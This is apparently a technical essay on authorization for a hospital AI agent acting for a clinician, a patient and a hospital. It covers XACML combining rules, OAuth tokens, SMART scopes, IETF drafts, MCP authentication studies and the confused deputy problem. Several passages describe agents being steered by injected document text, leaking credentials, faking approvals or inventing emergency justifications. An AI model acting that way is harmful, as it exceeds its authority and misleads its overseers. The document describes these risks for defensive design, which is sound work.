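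With first-applicable, the outcome depends on the order in which the principals are listed. The clinician has no say over requests 5 and 6, so when she comes first, the next principal on the list decides them. If that is the patient, the agent withholds the insurer's summary and sends the record to the app. If it is the hospital, the agent does the reverse, as it would if the hospital came first. An administrator who swaps the second and third entries changes both outcomes, possibly without realizing it.

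Putting the patient's policy first allows requests 1, 3, 4 and 6, which matches the last row of the table. It would still be a poor general rule, because she could hide her visit notes from a consultant treating her. The drug order is decided correctly only because somebody has already recorded that she has no authority over it. If the system were carelessly configured to treat her message asking for a lower dose as a permit, the agent would change the dose before checking the clinician's policy.

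The results in the last row also depend on facts, because they follow the legal position of each matter. The result for request 5 would change if the patient had never asked for the restriction, as would the result for request 6 if the hospital had a specific legal ground for refusing the app.

An engineer can build this with another XACML rule, *only-one-applicable*, which returns "indeterminate" whenever more than one policy covers a request. The rule is useless if each principal has one general policy, because at least two policies then cover each of the six requests, and all six return "indeterminate". It works if the hospital organizes its policies by matter, such as drug orders or disclosures to insurers, and each policy specifies whose answer counts. An overlap then produces an error that somebody has to resolve. For example, a summary for the insurer that quotes the treatment programme's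 notes would fall under two policies, and the agent would have to stop.

### When intersection works

Engineers often restrict a shared agent to the permissions that all its users have in common, which mathematicians call the intersection of the sets. The sets of requests that the clinician, the patient and the hospital permit are

$$C = \{1,2,3,4\}, \quad P = \{1,3,6\}, \quad H = \{1,2,3,4,5\}$$

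and the only requests in all three are 1 and 3. Request 4 drops out because it is missing from the patient's set. A set of permissions cannot show whether a request is missing because she refused it or because it was never hers to decide.

A better version counts only the principals who have a say. Let $P_i$ be the requests that principal $i$ permits and $S_i$ the requests on which that principal has a say. The agent may carry out request $r$ if

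$$r \in P_i \ \text{ for every } i \text{ with } r \in S_i$$

and at least one principal has a say. Without that last condition, the formula would allow anything that nobody had thought about. This version allows requests 1, 3 and 4, the same as deny-overrides. It still refuses request 6, because the hospital has a say about the app in the sense that it gave an answer, although its answer does not normally bind the patient.

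Intersection is the right rule along a single line of delegation, because nobody can pass on a permission they do not hold. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* defines an agent's authority as the intersection of the unexpired permissions held at each step from the original human to the agent. Ibrahim and Li similarly check every action against both the agent's own identity and the authority it received. If the clinician can change any drug order but the hospital has limited the agent to uncontrolled drugs, the agent can change only orders for uncontrolled drugs on her behalf.

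Neither the patient nor the clinician gets their authority from the other, so the hospital should first identify which party is entitled to decide a request. It should then let the agent do only what both that party's permissions and the agent's own limits allow. If the agent's limits rule out something the patient has a right to, such as sending her record to the app, the agent should refuse, but the hospital still has to get the record to her another way.

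### Reporting a conflict

Deny-overrides returns "deny" whether all three principals refuse or two permit and one refuses. If the log records only that result, someone reviewing it later cannot tell whether the principals disagreed.

Four-valued logic keeps this information. The logician Nuel Belnap developed one in the 1970s for computers that receive contradictory reports. Applied to permissions, it records each answer as a pair $(p, d)$, where $p$ is 1 if someone permits the request and $d$ is 1 if someone denies it. A permit is $(1,0)$, a denial is $(0,1)$, silence is $(0,0)$ and a conflict is $(1,1)$. Two answers combine by

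$$(p_1, d_1) \oplus (p_2, d_2) = (p_1 \lor p_2,\ d_1 \lor d_2)$$

where $\lor$ means "or", so a 1 on either side produces a 1. Requests 1, 3 and 4 come out as $(1,0)$. Requests 2, 5 and 6 come out as $(1,1)$, in whatever order the software reads the policies.

None of XACML's four possible answers to an access request means only that principals disagree. "Indeterminate" can result from a crashed database, a missing fact or two overlapping policies. A hospital that wants to know how often its principals disagree has to record disagreements separately.

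The enforcement point still has to act on the request when it receives the conflict value. Often the hospital has already decided who is entitled to resolve the dispute, and the software can look that up. Counting votes would be a bad substitute because it would release the treatment notes in request 2 to the clinician by two votes to one, although the law generally requires the written consent of the person who was outvoted.

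### Joint approval and referral to a human

Some actions need more than one person's permission. OASIS gives the example of a large financial transaction that needs approval from several people acting in different capacities, and XACML lets a policy label each approver by capacity. In a hospital, a minor and her parent may both have to consent before a treatment programme discloses her records. Two approvals from the parent would not satisfy a policy that requires one labelled "patient" and one labelled "parent". Such a policy is much narrower than one requiring every principal to permit everything, because it specifies who must agree to a particular action.

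Other requests need a human decision. The *Five-Plane* paper argues that "allow" and "deny" are too few outcomes for agents and adds six more: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. Escalating means sending the request to a person. For the hospital's agent, narrowing could mean opening only the cardiology notes when the agent asked for the whole record, and deferring could mean waiting for a parent's signature. The paper tests the policy engine's correctness and speed but leaves testing with a live agent for later, so its results don't show whether the extra outcomes work well in a busy clinic.

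Like any approval, a referral has to go to someone with authority over the matter. In request 6, the hospital's security staff can judge whether the app endangers its systems. In request 2, a privacy officer can look for the patient's signed consent but cannot consent for her. A form that only asks the officer to "approve" or "reject" the disclosure would make the officer a fourth principal, with powers the law does not give them.

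The hospital also has to decide what happens if nobody replies. For a disclosure, the agent should usually withhold the information, because the hospital can send it later but cannot recall it once sent. For a drug order, doing nothing can harm the patient, so the agent should promptly tell the clinician that the change has not gone through.

A message explaining a delay can disclose confidential information. XACML lets a decision point list missing attributes so that the requester can supply them and try again, but OASIS cautions against this where the list would compromise security. If the clinician receives the message "consent from the substance-use programme is missing", she learns that the patient went there. The system can avoid this by sending her a neutral message and sending the details only to the records office.

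### False claims about purpose

An attribute-based access decision is reliable only if the attributes are accurate. One attribute that matters throughout health care is the purpose of a request, which is at issue in a current lawsuit. Hospitals in national exchange networks generally share records when another provider requests them to treat a patient. On January 13, 2026, Epic and several health systems sued the health data company Health Gorilla and others, alleging that the defendants had abused this arrangement to obtain nearly 300,000 patient records. According to Wicklund (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the defendants used fictitious websites, shell companies and fake provider identification numbers, marketed the data to lawyers looking for clients, and added "junk data" to records to make it look as if they were treating the patients.

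GuardDog Telehealth, one of the defendants, admitted in a court filing that it had falsely represented itself as providing treatment in order to get records, MedCity News (2026) reports. Health Gorilla disputes its liability and asked the court in February 2026 to dismiss the case, arguing that the networks' internal processes should handle the dispute (MedCity News, 2026). It also said it had no actual knowledge of wrongdoing. An Epic spokesperson replied that Health Gorilla had a responsibility to know why others were taking the data, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health Gorilla files motion to dismiss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems*.

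SelfRx, another company involved in the dispute, denies authorizing anyone to request records in its name. According to Healthcare Dive, SelfRx says it had worked with a data broker, Unit 387, but never signed the contract that was supposed to govern its connection to the network. If that is true, the requests carried a false identity as well as a false purpose. The wider case was still ongoing in March 2026, and apart from GuardDog's admission, these claims remain allegations.

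Epic had made a similar complaint in March 2024 about Particle Health, another company that connects to the Carequality network, saying that some of Particle's customers used records for reasons unrelated to treatment. Particle has since brought an antitrust suit against Epic, which a judge declined to dismiss in full, so Epic's commercial interests are also in dispute. Staff could not check each stated purpose by hand, because more than 600,000 care providers use the network and it supports the exchange of a billion documents a month, according to Carequality figures reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Particle Health's antitrust lawsuit against Epic moves forward*.

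A perfectly written rule would not have stopped GuardDog, because "permit if the purpose is treatment" also permits a requester who lies about the purpose. Hu and colleagues recommend that attributes come from whoever has authority over them. For example, only a security office should be able to set a person's clearance. They also suggest recording how reliable and recent each attribute is, and using that in the decision. Instead of relying on the word "treatment" alone, a hospital could look for evidence that the requester did not write, such as an appointment or a referral in its own system. The drawback is that a genuine emergency department may have neither for a patient who arrived ten minutes ago.

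The follow-up agent can cause the same problem without fraud. If the enforcement point relies on the agent to label the purpose of each request, the agent will probably use "treatment", since its job is arranging care. But sending a summary to an insurer is for payment. The enforcement point should determine the purpose from the function the agent calls and the recipient of the data, and the agent should not be able to edit the purpose.

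### Emergency access

Strict rules sometimes block a clinician who urgently needs a record. Hospitals therefore often provide an emergency override, known as "breaking the glass". The clinician declares an emergency and gives a reason, the system opens the record, and someone reviews the access afterwards. In XACML terms, the declared emergency is an environment attribute, and recording the reason and alerting a reviewer are obligations.

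Under XACML, the enforcement point must refuse access if it cannot carry out an obligation, so an override that has to alert the privacy office fails when the alert service is down. The obligation should be something the system can always do, such as writing to a local log, and the system can send the alert from that log later.

The override can also become routine. If the ordinary rules wrongly exclude a night-shift team, its members will use the override every night to do their normal work. Reviewers then face a long list of harmless overrides, and someone snooping on a neighbour's record is hard to spot among them. A hospital can check for this by calculating the share of record openings in each department that used the override. A high share suggests that the ordinary rule is wrong, and the hospital should fix the rule before it blames the staff.

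An agent could make this worse because it can instantly produce a plausible reason for every override, which removes the small effort that makes a clinician hesitate. A clinician who has signed in personally should be the one to declare an emergency, and the declaration should cover one patient for a short time. The agent can show the clinician that the option exists but should not select it for her.

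### Policies and attributes from a language model

Writing rules by hand is slow, but a language model can help with some of it. Zhou and Zhang survey several approaches. ShieldAgent extracts logical rules from policy documents, and GuardAgent writes code that performs the checks. Conseca derives a policy for each task from context that someone has designated as trustworthy. Other systems predict what a user would choose to share. Janus first applies the user's standing rules, then passes any calls that those rules do not approve to an assistant that can consult the user.

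Each approach can fail in a different way. A model that translates a policy document can change its meaning, for instance by turning "the hospital may disclose" into "the hospital must disclose". A policy derived from the task inherits any error in the supposedly trusted context. Zhou and Zhang also note that checking whether an action contributes to the task tests its relevance but does not grant authority. Sending the insurer a summary may help with the follow-up even if the patient has forbidden it. A prediction that she would probably agree cannot replace the written consent in request 2.

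The case is stronger for letting a model draft rules that a person checks before they take effect. The reviewer can run the six requests through the draft and compare the results with the expected answers, then change one fact at a time. Removing the patient's restriction should release the insurer's summary, and withdrawing her consent should block access to the treatment notes. A draft that handles all six requests correctly can still mishandle others, but these checks catch gross errors with little effort.

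Letting the model supply attributes while the agent is running is riskier. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) point out that ABAC assumes fresh attributes, while an agent's policy inputs can include text written by strangers, such as a document containing the words "also copy Bob". They argue that data should never widen an agent's authority. They prove this property for their formal model under stated assumptions but have not measured it in a deployed system.

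In the hospital, this suggests that the agent can withhold information on a model's judgement alone, but should not release it on that basis. The agent can hold back a letter that a model thinks seems to come from a substance-use programme until someone checks it, but if a model concludes from an email that the patient has consented, the agent should look for the signed form. A wrongly flagged letter might mention a drug interaction that the clinician needs to know about, so each flag should start a quick human check, and the hospital should track how many flags turn out to be wrong.

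## Issuing credentials that carry limited authority

The hospital's policy may let the agent read a patient's visit notes for the clinician, but the record service must still check at each call which agent is calling and for whom. The agent shows this with an *access token*, a credential that software presents to a service to show what someone has allowed it to do. Such tokens are usually issued through OAuth 2.0, which a hospital can use to give the follow-up agent far less access than a clinician's full account has. However, a token normally identifies one person the software acts for, and this agent has three principals.

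### An OAuth grant from request to service call

Suppose the clinician wants the agent to read a patient's visit notes, as in request 1. OAuth calls the agent the *client*. The hospital's *authorization server* issues tokens, and the record service, which OAuth calls a *resource server*, holds the notes. For a person who delegates to an agent, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, recommend OAuth's "authorization code grant". Their document is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The grant has five steps:

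1. The agent sends the clinician's browser to the authorization server, along with the agent's identifier, the scopes it wants and a return address. The authorization server checks that it knows the agent and that the agent registered this address.
2. The clinician signs in, and the authorization server checks her identity, preferably with a passkey or another method that a fake website cannot capture. It then shows her what the agent wants, and she approves or refuses.
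3. If she approves, the authorization server sends her browser back to the agent with a short-lived code.
4. The agent exchanges the code for an access token. The authorization server first checks the code, the agent's own credentials and a one-time secret that the agent created in step 1. Someone who intercepts the code cannot use it without that secret.
5. The agent sends the token to the record service and asks for the notes. The record service checks who issued the token, whether it has expired, whether the issuer intended it for this service and whether its scope covers the request. It then applies the hospital's access policy.

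The agent never receives the clinician's password. Kasselman and colleagues also forbid letting the language model access any of the agent's credentials, because a malicious document could cause the model to reveal them. Ordinary code around the model should attach the token to each call.

The clinician's approval in step 2 lets the agent act for her, but it does not expand her own permissions, and nobody has asked the patient. If the scope covers notes from the substance-use treatment programme, the patient's refusal can take effect only in step 5, and only if the hospital's policy includes it.

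### Token exchange

Often the clinician has signed in to a different program, such as the hospital's record software, which already holds a token for her. *Token exchange*, the standard by Jones and colleagues, lets the agent use that token to get one of its own. The agent sends the authorization server a *subject token*, which represents the clinician, and an *actor token*, which represents the agent. It also specifies the service it will call and the scopes it is requesting. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this clinician. The clinician's token can include a "may_act" field that identifies who may act for her.

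In simplified form, the new token might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "hospital-authorization-server",
  "sub": "clinician-204",
  "act": { "sub": "follow-up-agent" },
  "aud": "hospital-record-service",
  "scope": "patient/DocumentReference.rs",
  "patient": "patient-881",
  "exp": 1796472000
}
```

The "sub" field identifies the person the agent acts for, and "act" identifies the agent. The "iss" field identifies the issuer, "aud" identifies the service that should accept the token, and "exp" gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here noon UTC on December 5, 2026. The hospital added the "patient" field to show whose record the agent may open. Without "act", the agent would be impersonating the clinician, because the record service could not distinguish the agent's request from the clinician's own.

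The identifier in "sub" has to be one the receiving service recognizes. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), another IETF draft, requires the user's identifier at the service that holds the data, not the one the agent uses internally. If an app knows the patient as "user 17" and the hospital knows her by a record number, the authorization server has to match the two. A wrong match could send the app another patient's record.

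Normally, anyone who steals a token can use it. McGuinness's blog post *Standardize act across assertion grants and JWT access tokens* shows a token that contains a fingerprint of the agent's cryptographic key. The agent must prove that it holds the key, so a stolen token is useless without it. Kasselman and colleagues advise that tools exchange the agent's token for a new one rather than forward it to other services, because each forwarding creates another opportunity for theft.

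### SMART scopes for health records

Many health record systems use SMART on FHIR. FHIR is a standard for exchanging health records, which it divides into types such as appointments, documents and medication orders. SMART defines OAuth scopes for those types. In the scope `patient/DocumentReference.rs`, `patient` is the level of access, `DocumentReference` is the type of record, and `r` and `s` allow reading and searching.

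| Level | What it covers | What the follow-up agent could read |
|---|---|---|
| `patient/` | One patient's data | This patient's documents |
| `user/` | Whatever the authorizing user may see | Documents of every patient whose record the clinician may open |
| `system/` | Whatever the hospital configured the client to see | Potentially every patient's documents, whoever is asking |

A `patient/` scope specifies whose data the agent may read but does not show who gave permission. The patient can grant it from her own account, or a clinician can grant it by opening the agent from the patient's chart, so finding `patient/` in a token does not mean that the patient agreed. The scope can also be too broad for the task. If the hospital stores the treatment programme's letters with its other documents, the scope in the example covers them too, unless the hospital narrows the scope to certain categories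 of document or blocks the letters in its policy.

A `user/` scope suits work that involves many patients, such as finding everyone who is overdue for a follow-up. For one patient's appointment, it gives the agent access to hundreds of records it does not need.

SMART's `system/` scopes are intended for software that runs without a user, such as a nightly export. The agent signs in as itself, so "sub" contains the agent's identifier, and the token identifies neither the clinician nor the patient as a principal. Suppose the clinician asks for the treatment programme's notes in request 2 and the agent presents a `system/` token. The record service checks only that the hospital has allowed this agent to read documents, so it returns the notes regardless of who asked for them, or whether anyone did.

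The service can't detect the conflict because it receives only the hospital's permissions. Developers may find such a token attractive because the agent rarely runs into a missing permission. A hospital that uses one has to check the clinician's and patient's permissions elsewhere, for example at a policy enforcement point in front of the record service. That check should take the requester's identity from their signed-in session, not from the agent's account of who asked.

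### Rich authorization requests

A scope states a category of access. For example, `user/MedicationRequest.u` lets the agent update medication orders but does not limit the drug or the dose. An OAuth extension called *rich authorization requests* lets the agent ask for a specific operation instead. For the drug change in request 4, it could send:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "medication_order_change",
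  "actions": ["update"],
  "identifier": "order-5512",
  "dose_from": "50 mg daily",
  "dose_to": "25 mg daily"
}]
```

The authorization server can show these details to the clinician and copy them into the token. The ordering system then compares them with the change the agent submits, and rejects the change if the dose or order is different. The extension defines the structure of these details but leaves most of the contents to each application, so the hospital has to define what "medication_order_change" means and program both systems to check it.

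Liu and colleagues go further by putting a whole policy in the request. In their example, a shopping agent may add items to a cart if the amount is at most $50. The service evaluates the policy when a call arrives. An ordinary scope can still set an outer limit. The follow-up agent's policy could allow it to book any free slot with a particular clinician in the next three weeks.

The extension works less well when the agent does not yet know what it will need. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, give the example of an agent planning a picnic, which may not know the price of a park shelter until it has completed several other steps. They suggest that the user approve limits first and that the authorization server check each later request against them. This is sensible for appointments, since a patient can safely approve "any morning next week",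 but a clinician who approved "any dose below 50 mg" would be leaving a medical judgement to the agent.

### One subject and three principals

An OAuth token has one "sub" field, which identifies the person the agent acts for. Its "act" fields can be nested to list several agents that handled the same task, but they cannot add a second principal. A hospital therefore has to issue a separate token for each principal, make its services look up the other principals' decisions, or adopt a new format that holds several grants.

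Separate tokens work with existing services, and each call clearly identifies one principal. But OAuth tokens record only permission. If the patient refuses a request, the authorization server returns an error and issues no token. In request 5, the agent can still send the insurer's summary with the hospital's token, and the mail service receives a valid permission with no sign of the patient's refusal. The lack of a token from the patient does not show that she refused. The agent could also use the wrong token, such as the clinician's token for a dose change that only the patient requested.

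With a lookup, the token identifies the principal whose authority the agent is using, and the policy decision point checks whether anyone else's decision matters. The hospital can then apply the conflict rules it has already written. For the six requests, the division could look like this:

| | Request | Principal in "sub" | What the service must also check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the visit notes | Clinician | The limits the hospital has set for this task |
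| 2 | Let the clinician read the treatment programme's notes | Clinician | The patient's written consent |
| 3 | Book a follow-up | Patient | The hospital's booking rules |
| 4 | Change a drug order | Clinician | Her approval of this exact change |
| 5 | Send the insurer a summary | Hospital | Any restriction the patient has requested |
| 6 | Send the record to the patient's app | Patient | Any specific legal ground for refusal |

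A lookup works only where the hospital runs the service or can put a check in front of it. It also relies on current consent records.

A new format would be most useful when the agent calls a service outside the hospital, because that service cannot query the hospital's consent register. A token could contain three signed entries, each recording "permit", "deny" or "no say". But the outside service would still have to know which principal is entitled to decide, and two services with different rules for combining the entries could reach opposite results from the same token. An entry from the treatment programme would also reveal to every recipient that the patient had been there.

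For a single hospital, the best choice is one token per call combined with a lookup in the patient consent records. This requires no new standard, and the hospital needs those records anyway. Rich authorization requests can carry the reference number of the patient's consent form, so the record service can check the right form. Chen and colleagues point out that the extension does not define a common meaning for such fields, so a service at another hospital could not be relied on to interpret them.

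### Proposed standards

The IETF has received many proposals for agents but has not settled on one. At a June 2026 meeting of its OAuth group, George Fletcher presented 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026). Anyone can submit a draft, and each version expires within six months. Fletcher said there were more than he could process and asked how many of the designs anyone had deployed.

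Several drafts that appear to address multiple principals provide no token in which a patient, a clinician and a hospital can each permit or refuse the same request. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) uses "multi-principal" for an agent acting for one human user across organizations. *OAuth2.0 Extension for Multi-AI Agent Collaboration* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) authorizes a group of agents to work on one task. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) keeps the usual arrangement of one principal in "sub" and the agent in "act". *The Mandate JWT (MJWT) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) ties the agent's authority to one named human.

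Chen and colleagues come closest. They describe a *data subject*, a person whose data an agent accesses on somebody else's authorization. Their example is a chain of agents that processes an insurance claim. They want the data subject to be able to authorize the access, and services to be able to establish what authority permits it. They find that OAuth has no common way to represent this, and their draft sets out requirements without proposing a solution. Their definition also excludes anyone who takes part in the authorization, so it covers a patient whose clinician uses the agent without involving her, but not a patient who also instructs the agent herself.

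Even with one principal, the drafts differ on where to put the agent's name. Kasselman and colleagues put it in the "client_id" field, while Liu and colleagues put it in "act". A service that checks only one of these fields may not detect that an agent is calling. McGuinness wants a common profile for this reason. His blog example also labels one party as a user and the other as an AI agent.

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has made the most progress. The IETF's working group on software identity, WIMSE, adopted it, and by September 2026 a working-group version had replaced it, according to the IETF's page for the draft. Adoption means the group will develop the document, not that the IETF has approved it. According to the minutes of a June meeting (IETF, 2026), Yaron Sheffer supported the work but said its treatment of authorization was unclear and it felt like a "shopping list of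 standards".

Some participants doubt that additions to OAuth will be enough. Fletcher told the June meeting that delegation needs something more capable than "sub" and "act", and mentioned parents acting for children as a case to consider. Dick Hardt argued that OAuth lacks the right foundation and said that AAuth, an alternative, already had three deployments. In IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a "person server" represents the user and manages which tools the agent can call. That could give a patient better control of her own agent, but a hospital would still need a rule for when her server permits something and the clinician's refuses it. Pieter Kasselman expected some changes to take nearly a decade because organizations replace infrastructure slowly.

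The OpenID Foundation paper does not offer a new format either. South concludes that OAuth works well when an agent serves one user inside one organization. For agents that serve several people, South suggests attribute-based access control but warns that any implementation will be complex. Attribute-based access control is close to the lookup approach, since the service decides using facts beyond those in the token.

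In February 2026, the NCCoE, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requested comments on a concept paper about agent identity and authorization. A concept paper outlines a possible project, so it does not yet set requirements for hospitals.

### Authentication on deployed tool servers

Many services that agents use lack even basic authentication. Agents often reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two security search engines to find 28,715 possible MCP servers, then sent each one the protocol's opening message and confirmed that 7,973 were live.

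| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Anyone who could reach the servers in the first row could use their tools. The researchers examined a random selection, and most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database that its owner had meant to keep internal, and it exposed more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

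The researchers then looked for flaws in the OAuth servers, concentrating on 1,118 that advertised *dynamic client registration*, in which software registers itself with the authorization server without anyone approving it. After removing duplicates and servers they could not test, they had 119 left. All 119 had at least one flaw, for a total of 325. Many of the flaws could expose private information or let an attacker take over an account. Flaws in dynamic registration affected 96.6% of the 119, which is less surprising because the researchers had chosen servers with this feature. South objects to open registration in principle, because it creates clients that nobody can trace to an accountable person or company.

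These 119 servers are about 5% of the OAuth servers in the study and are not a random sample. The researchers excluded 316 servers because strict company access controls prevented testing, and a hospital's servers may well resemble the excluded ones. The study still shows that using OAuth is poor evidence that a server is secure, though it doesn't show that every OAuth server has a flaw.

A second study, *Exposed by Design* (2026), audited 414 MCP servers and found at least one authentication weakness in 380 of them. It reports that 91.8% lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the study by Zhou and colleagues, so the share depends heavily on which servers researchers examine.

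According to Zhou and colleagues, the first version of MCP did not require authentication for remote servers. A March 2025 revision required OAuth for authentication over the web, and a June 2025 revision required servers to check that a token was meant for them. A hospital that connects its agent to an outside tool should therefore ask which version the server follows, then test that it refuses an expired token, a token for another service and a request with no token.

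### Consent fatigue and approval of one operation

An agent can ask for permission much faster than a person can read the requests. South describes a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it attracts the most clicks. The agent might make hundreds of calls within seconds to pause campaigns, change bids and transfer funds. If the analyst had to approve each call, she would soon approve them without reading them, a problem known as *consent fatigue*. South recommends that users set limits beforehand, such as a maximum budget, and that the system ask again only about unusual or risky actions.

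IETF's *OAuth Scope Aggregation* (2026) proposes another way to reduce prompts. The agent works out which scopes a whole task needs and requests them together from each authorization server. This helps when one user can grant everything, but in request 2 the patient's consent would still be missing even if the clinician approved every scope.

A prompt may also arrive long after the request that caused it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic. On Tuesday, she receives a request for permission to book a park, with no mention of the picnic. She can either block a legitimate task or approve something she does not understand. OAuth has no standard way to carry the reason from the agent to the consent screen. A hospital can add the reason to its own screens, but it should take that reason from the patient's recorded request, because an agent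 that has misunderstood the task could write a convincing explanation for the wrong action.

Chen and colleagues also describe actions that produce no prompt because an earlier grant covers them. A clinician who once approved updates to medication orders might never hear about a particular dose change. For irreversible or high-impact actions, they want the approval to cover the exact details and the service to check that approval before acting.

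An OpenID standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets the agent request such approval. The agent contacts the authorization server, which sends a request to the clinician's phone. The request can include a message about what she is approving, and the agent can continue with other work while it waits. If she agrees to reduce the dose from 50 mg to 25 mg, the authorization server can issue a token for that change alone. Kasselman and colleagues note that the client always initiates CIBA, so it works poorly when the need for approval arises partway through a task. For instance, the ordering system might detect a drug interaction after the agent has submitted the change, and the clinician would need to be asked again.

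The approval must go through the authorization server. According to Kasselman and colleagues, clicking "approve" in the agent's own window is not sufficient authorization. One reason is that the agent's software controls that window and could misreport what the clinician did. Chen and colleagues add that agents can now press such buttons themselves, and recommend methods an agent cannot fake, such as a fingerprint scan or a confirmation on the user's phone.

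Liu and colleagues propose storing a record of each approval in the token, including the text on the screen, the user's action and the time. The authorization server signs the record to protect it from later changes. But their sample record describes the action as a button click, which would prove little if the agent was operating the browser at the time.

In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South describes, the user approves a general instruction by signing an "Intent Mandate" and a specific purchase by signing a "Cart Mandate." For tasks the user has authorized in advance, the agent can create the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase meets the user's conditions exactly. A hospital could handle bookings this way, letting the agent choose any slot within the patient's limits because the patient can cancel it later. The agent should ask the clinician about every dose change.

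Chen and colleagues argue that a person should be able to give separate permissions for her own use of a service, the service's built-in AI and an outside agent she has chosen, so that approving one does not automatically approve another. A patient might let the hospital's assistant read her notes but refuse an outside app, or the reverse. OAuth has no reliable standard way to tell these callers apart, and a built-in assistant may never go through the authorization server. The hospital would have to route its assistant through the same checks before the patient's choice could affect it.

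## Preventing one principal from using another's authority

The clinician's token shows that she has let the agent act for her, but not that she made the request the agent is working on. If the agent uses her access to carry out the patient's request, the token is still genuine, so the record service has no basis for refusing access. Programs misused authority in this way long before they contained language models. The name for this problem, the "confused deputy", comes from a case involving a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run.

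### The compiler and the billing file

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes events from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Anyone who ran a compiler there could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and stored them in a file called STAT in a system directory. To let it update STAT, Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory, including BILL, which held the company's billing records.

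A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked whether the compiler had permission to write there. It did, so the compiler overwrote the file, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy considers several repairs to the compiler and rejects them. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to the system directory, but some users might legitimately have access to it. It could refuse BILL by name, but other files there were sensitive too, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new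 one appeared. The rules for opening a file kept growing, and the last version Hardy wrote down contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

He traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The user lent it hers by running it, and Tymshare had given it access to the directory. When the compiler asked to open a file, it had no way to indicate which of the two it was using. Let $U$ be the files the user may write to and $T$ the files the compiler may write to for Tymshare. The operating system allowed any file in

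$$U \cup T$$

so it allowed BILL. The intersection $U \cap T$ would have protected BILL, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording statistics, because ordinary users had no access to STAT. The right rule depends on what each write is for: debugging output must go to a file in $U$, and statistics must go to STAT.

Engineers call the compiler's kind of access *ambient authority*. A program with ambient authority only needs to name a resource and an operation, and the system checks the request against everything the program may do. Most software works this way. For example, a web browser can attach a user's login cookie to any request to her bank's website, and attackers have exploited this by creating pages that make the browser send requests she never intended.

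### Capabilities and access lists

Hardy's solution was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for her output file instead of a file name. She would have no capability for BILL, so she couldn't pass one on. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT alone, which it would use to record statistics.

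An access list records who may use a resource and how. Hardy leaves it to the reader to show that access lists do not solve the compiler problem, and the proof is short. Suppose the list makes its decision from the program, the operation and the file:

$$f(\text{compiler}, \text{write}, \text{STAT})$$

The answer must be "permit" when the compiler records statistics and "deny" when a user has named STAT as the place for her debugging output. The inputs are the same in both cases, so no list of this kind can give both answers.

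But this argument fails if the request also specifies which authority to use. Tymshare added a way for a program to "switch hats" between its two authorities. The compiler could then ask to open the debugging file under the user's authority, and a request for BILL would fail. Hardy complains that some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and that permissions for things other than files needed separate fixes. These problems make the approach awkward but not impossible.

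Ordinary operating systems also combine access lists with capabilities. Lecture slides from UT Austin present the file descriptor, a handle to one open file, as a capability inside a system that uses access lists. The user's own software can open the output file, at which point the system checks her permission against the access list, and then pass the open handle to the compiler. Hardy distrusted such mixtures because some had combined the disadvantages of both. However, a hospital has little choice but to use one, since its record system almost certainly uses access lists already.

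Hardy is therefore right that access lists based only on the program's identity cannot prevent the fault. A list that also specifies whom the program must be acting for can prevent it, provided that the program identifies that party correctly every time.

### External IDs at Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, uses such a check. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* gives the example of Example Corp, a company that monitors its customers' AWS accounts to help them cut costs. Without the safeguard, one customer could use Example Corp to reach another's account:

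1. Customer A creates a *role*, a set of permissions that another account can temporarily use, and specifies that Example Corp may use it.
2. Customer A gives Example Corp the name of the role, which isn't secret.
3. Customer B also hires Example Corp and gives it the name of customer A's role.
4. When customer B asks for a report, Example Corp uses that role. AWS sees a request from Example Corp, which the role trusts, and lets it into customer A's account.

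The remedy is an *external ID*. Example Corp assigns 12345 to customer A and 67890 to customer B. Customer A adds a condition to the role so that AWS accepts a request only if it includes 12345. Example Corp's software attaches the ID of whichever customer made the request. When customer B asks for a report on customer A's account, the request includes 67890, and AWS refuses it.

The ID works even if customer B knows customer A's ID, because customer B can't control which ID Example Corp sends. AWS insists that Example Corp generate the IDs because customer B could otherwise choose 12345, customer A's ID.

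AWS keeps its access lists and adds the missing fact to each request. This protection depends on Example Corp attaching the right ID and each customer adding the condition. FireMon's *Advanced Techniques for Defending AWS ExternalID and Cross-Account AssumeRole Access* cites research by the security company Praetorian, which found that 37% of 90 vendors had not implemented external IDs correctly. AWS advises companies like Example Corp to test each new role by trying to use it without the ID and, if that works, not to store the role until the customer has fixed it.

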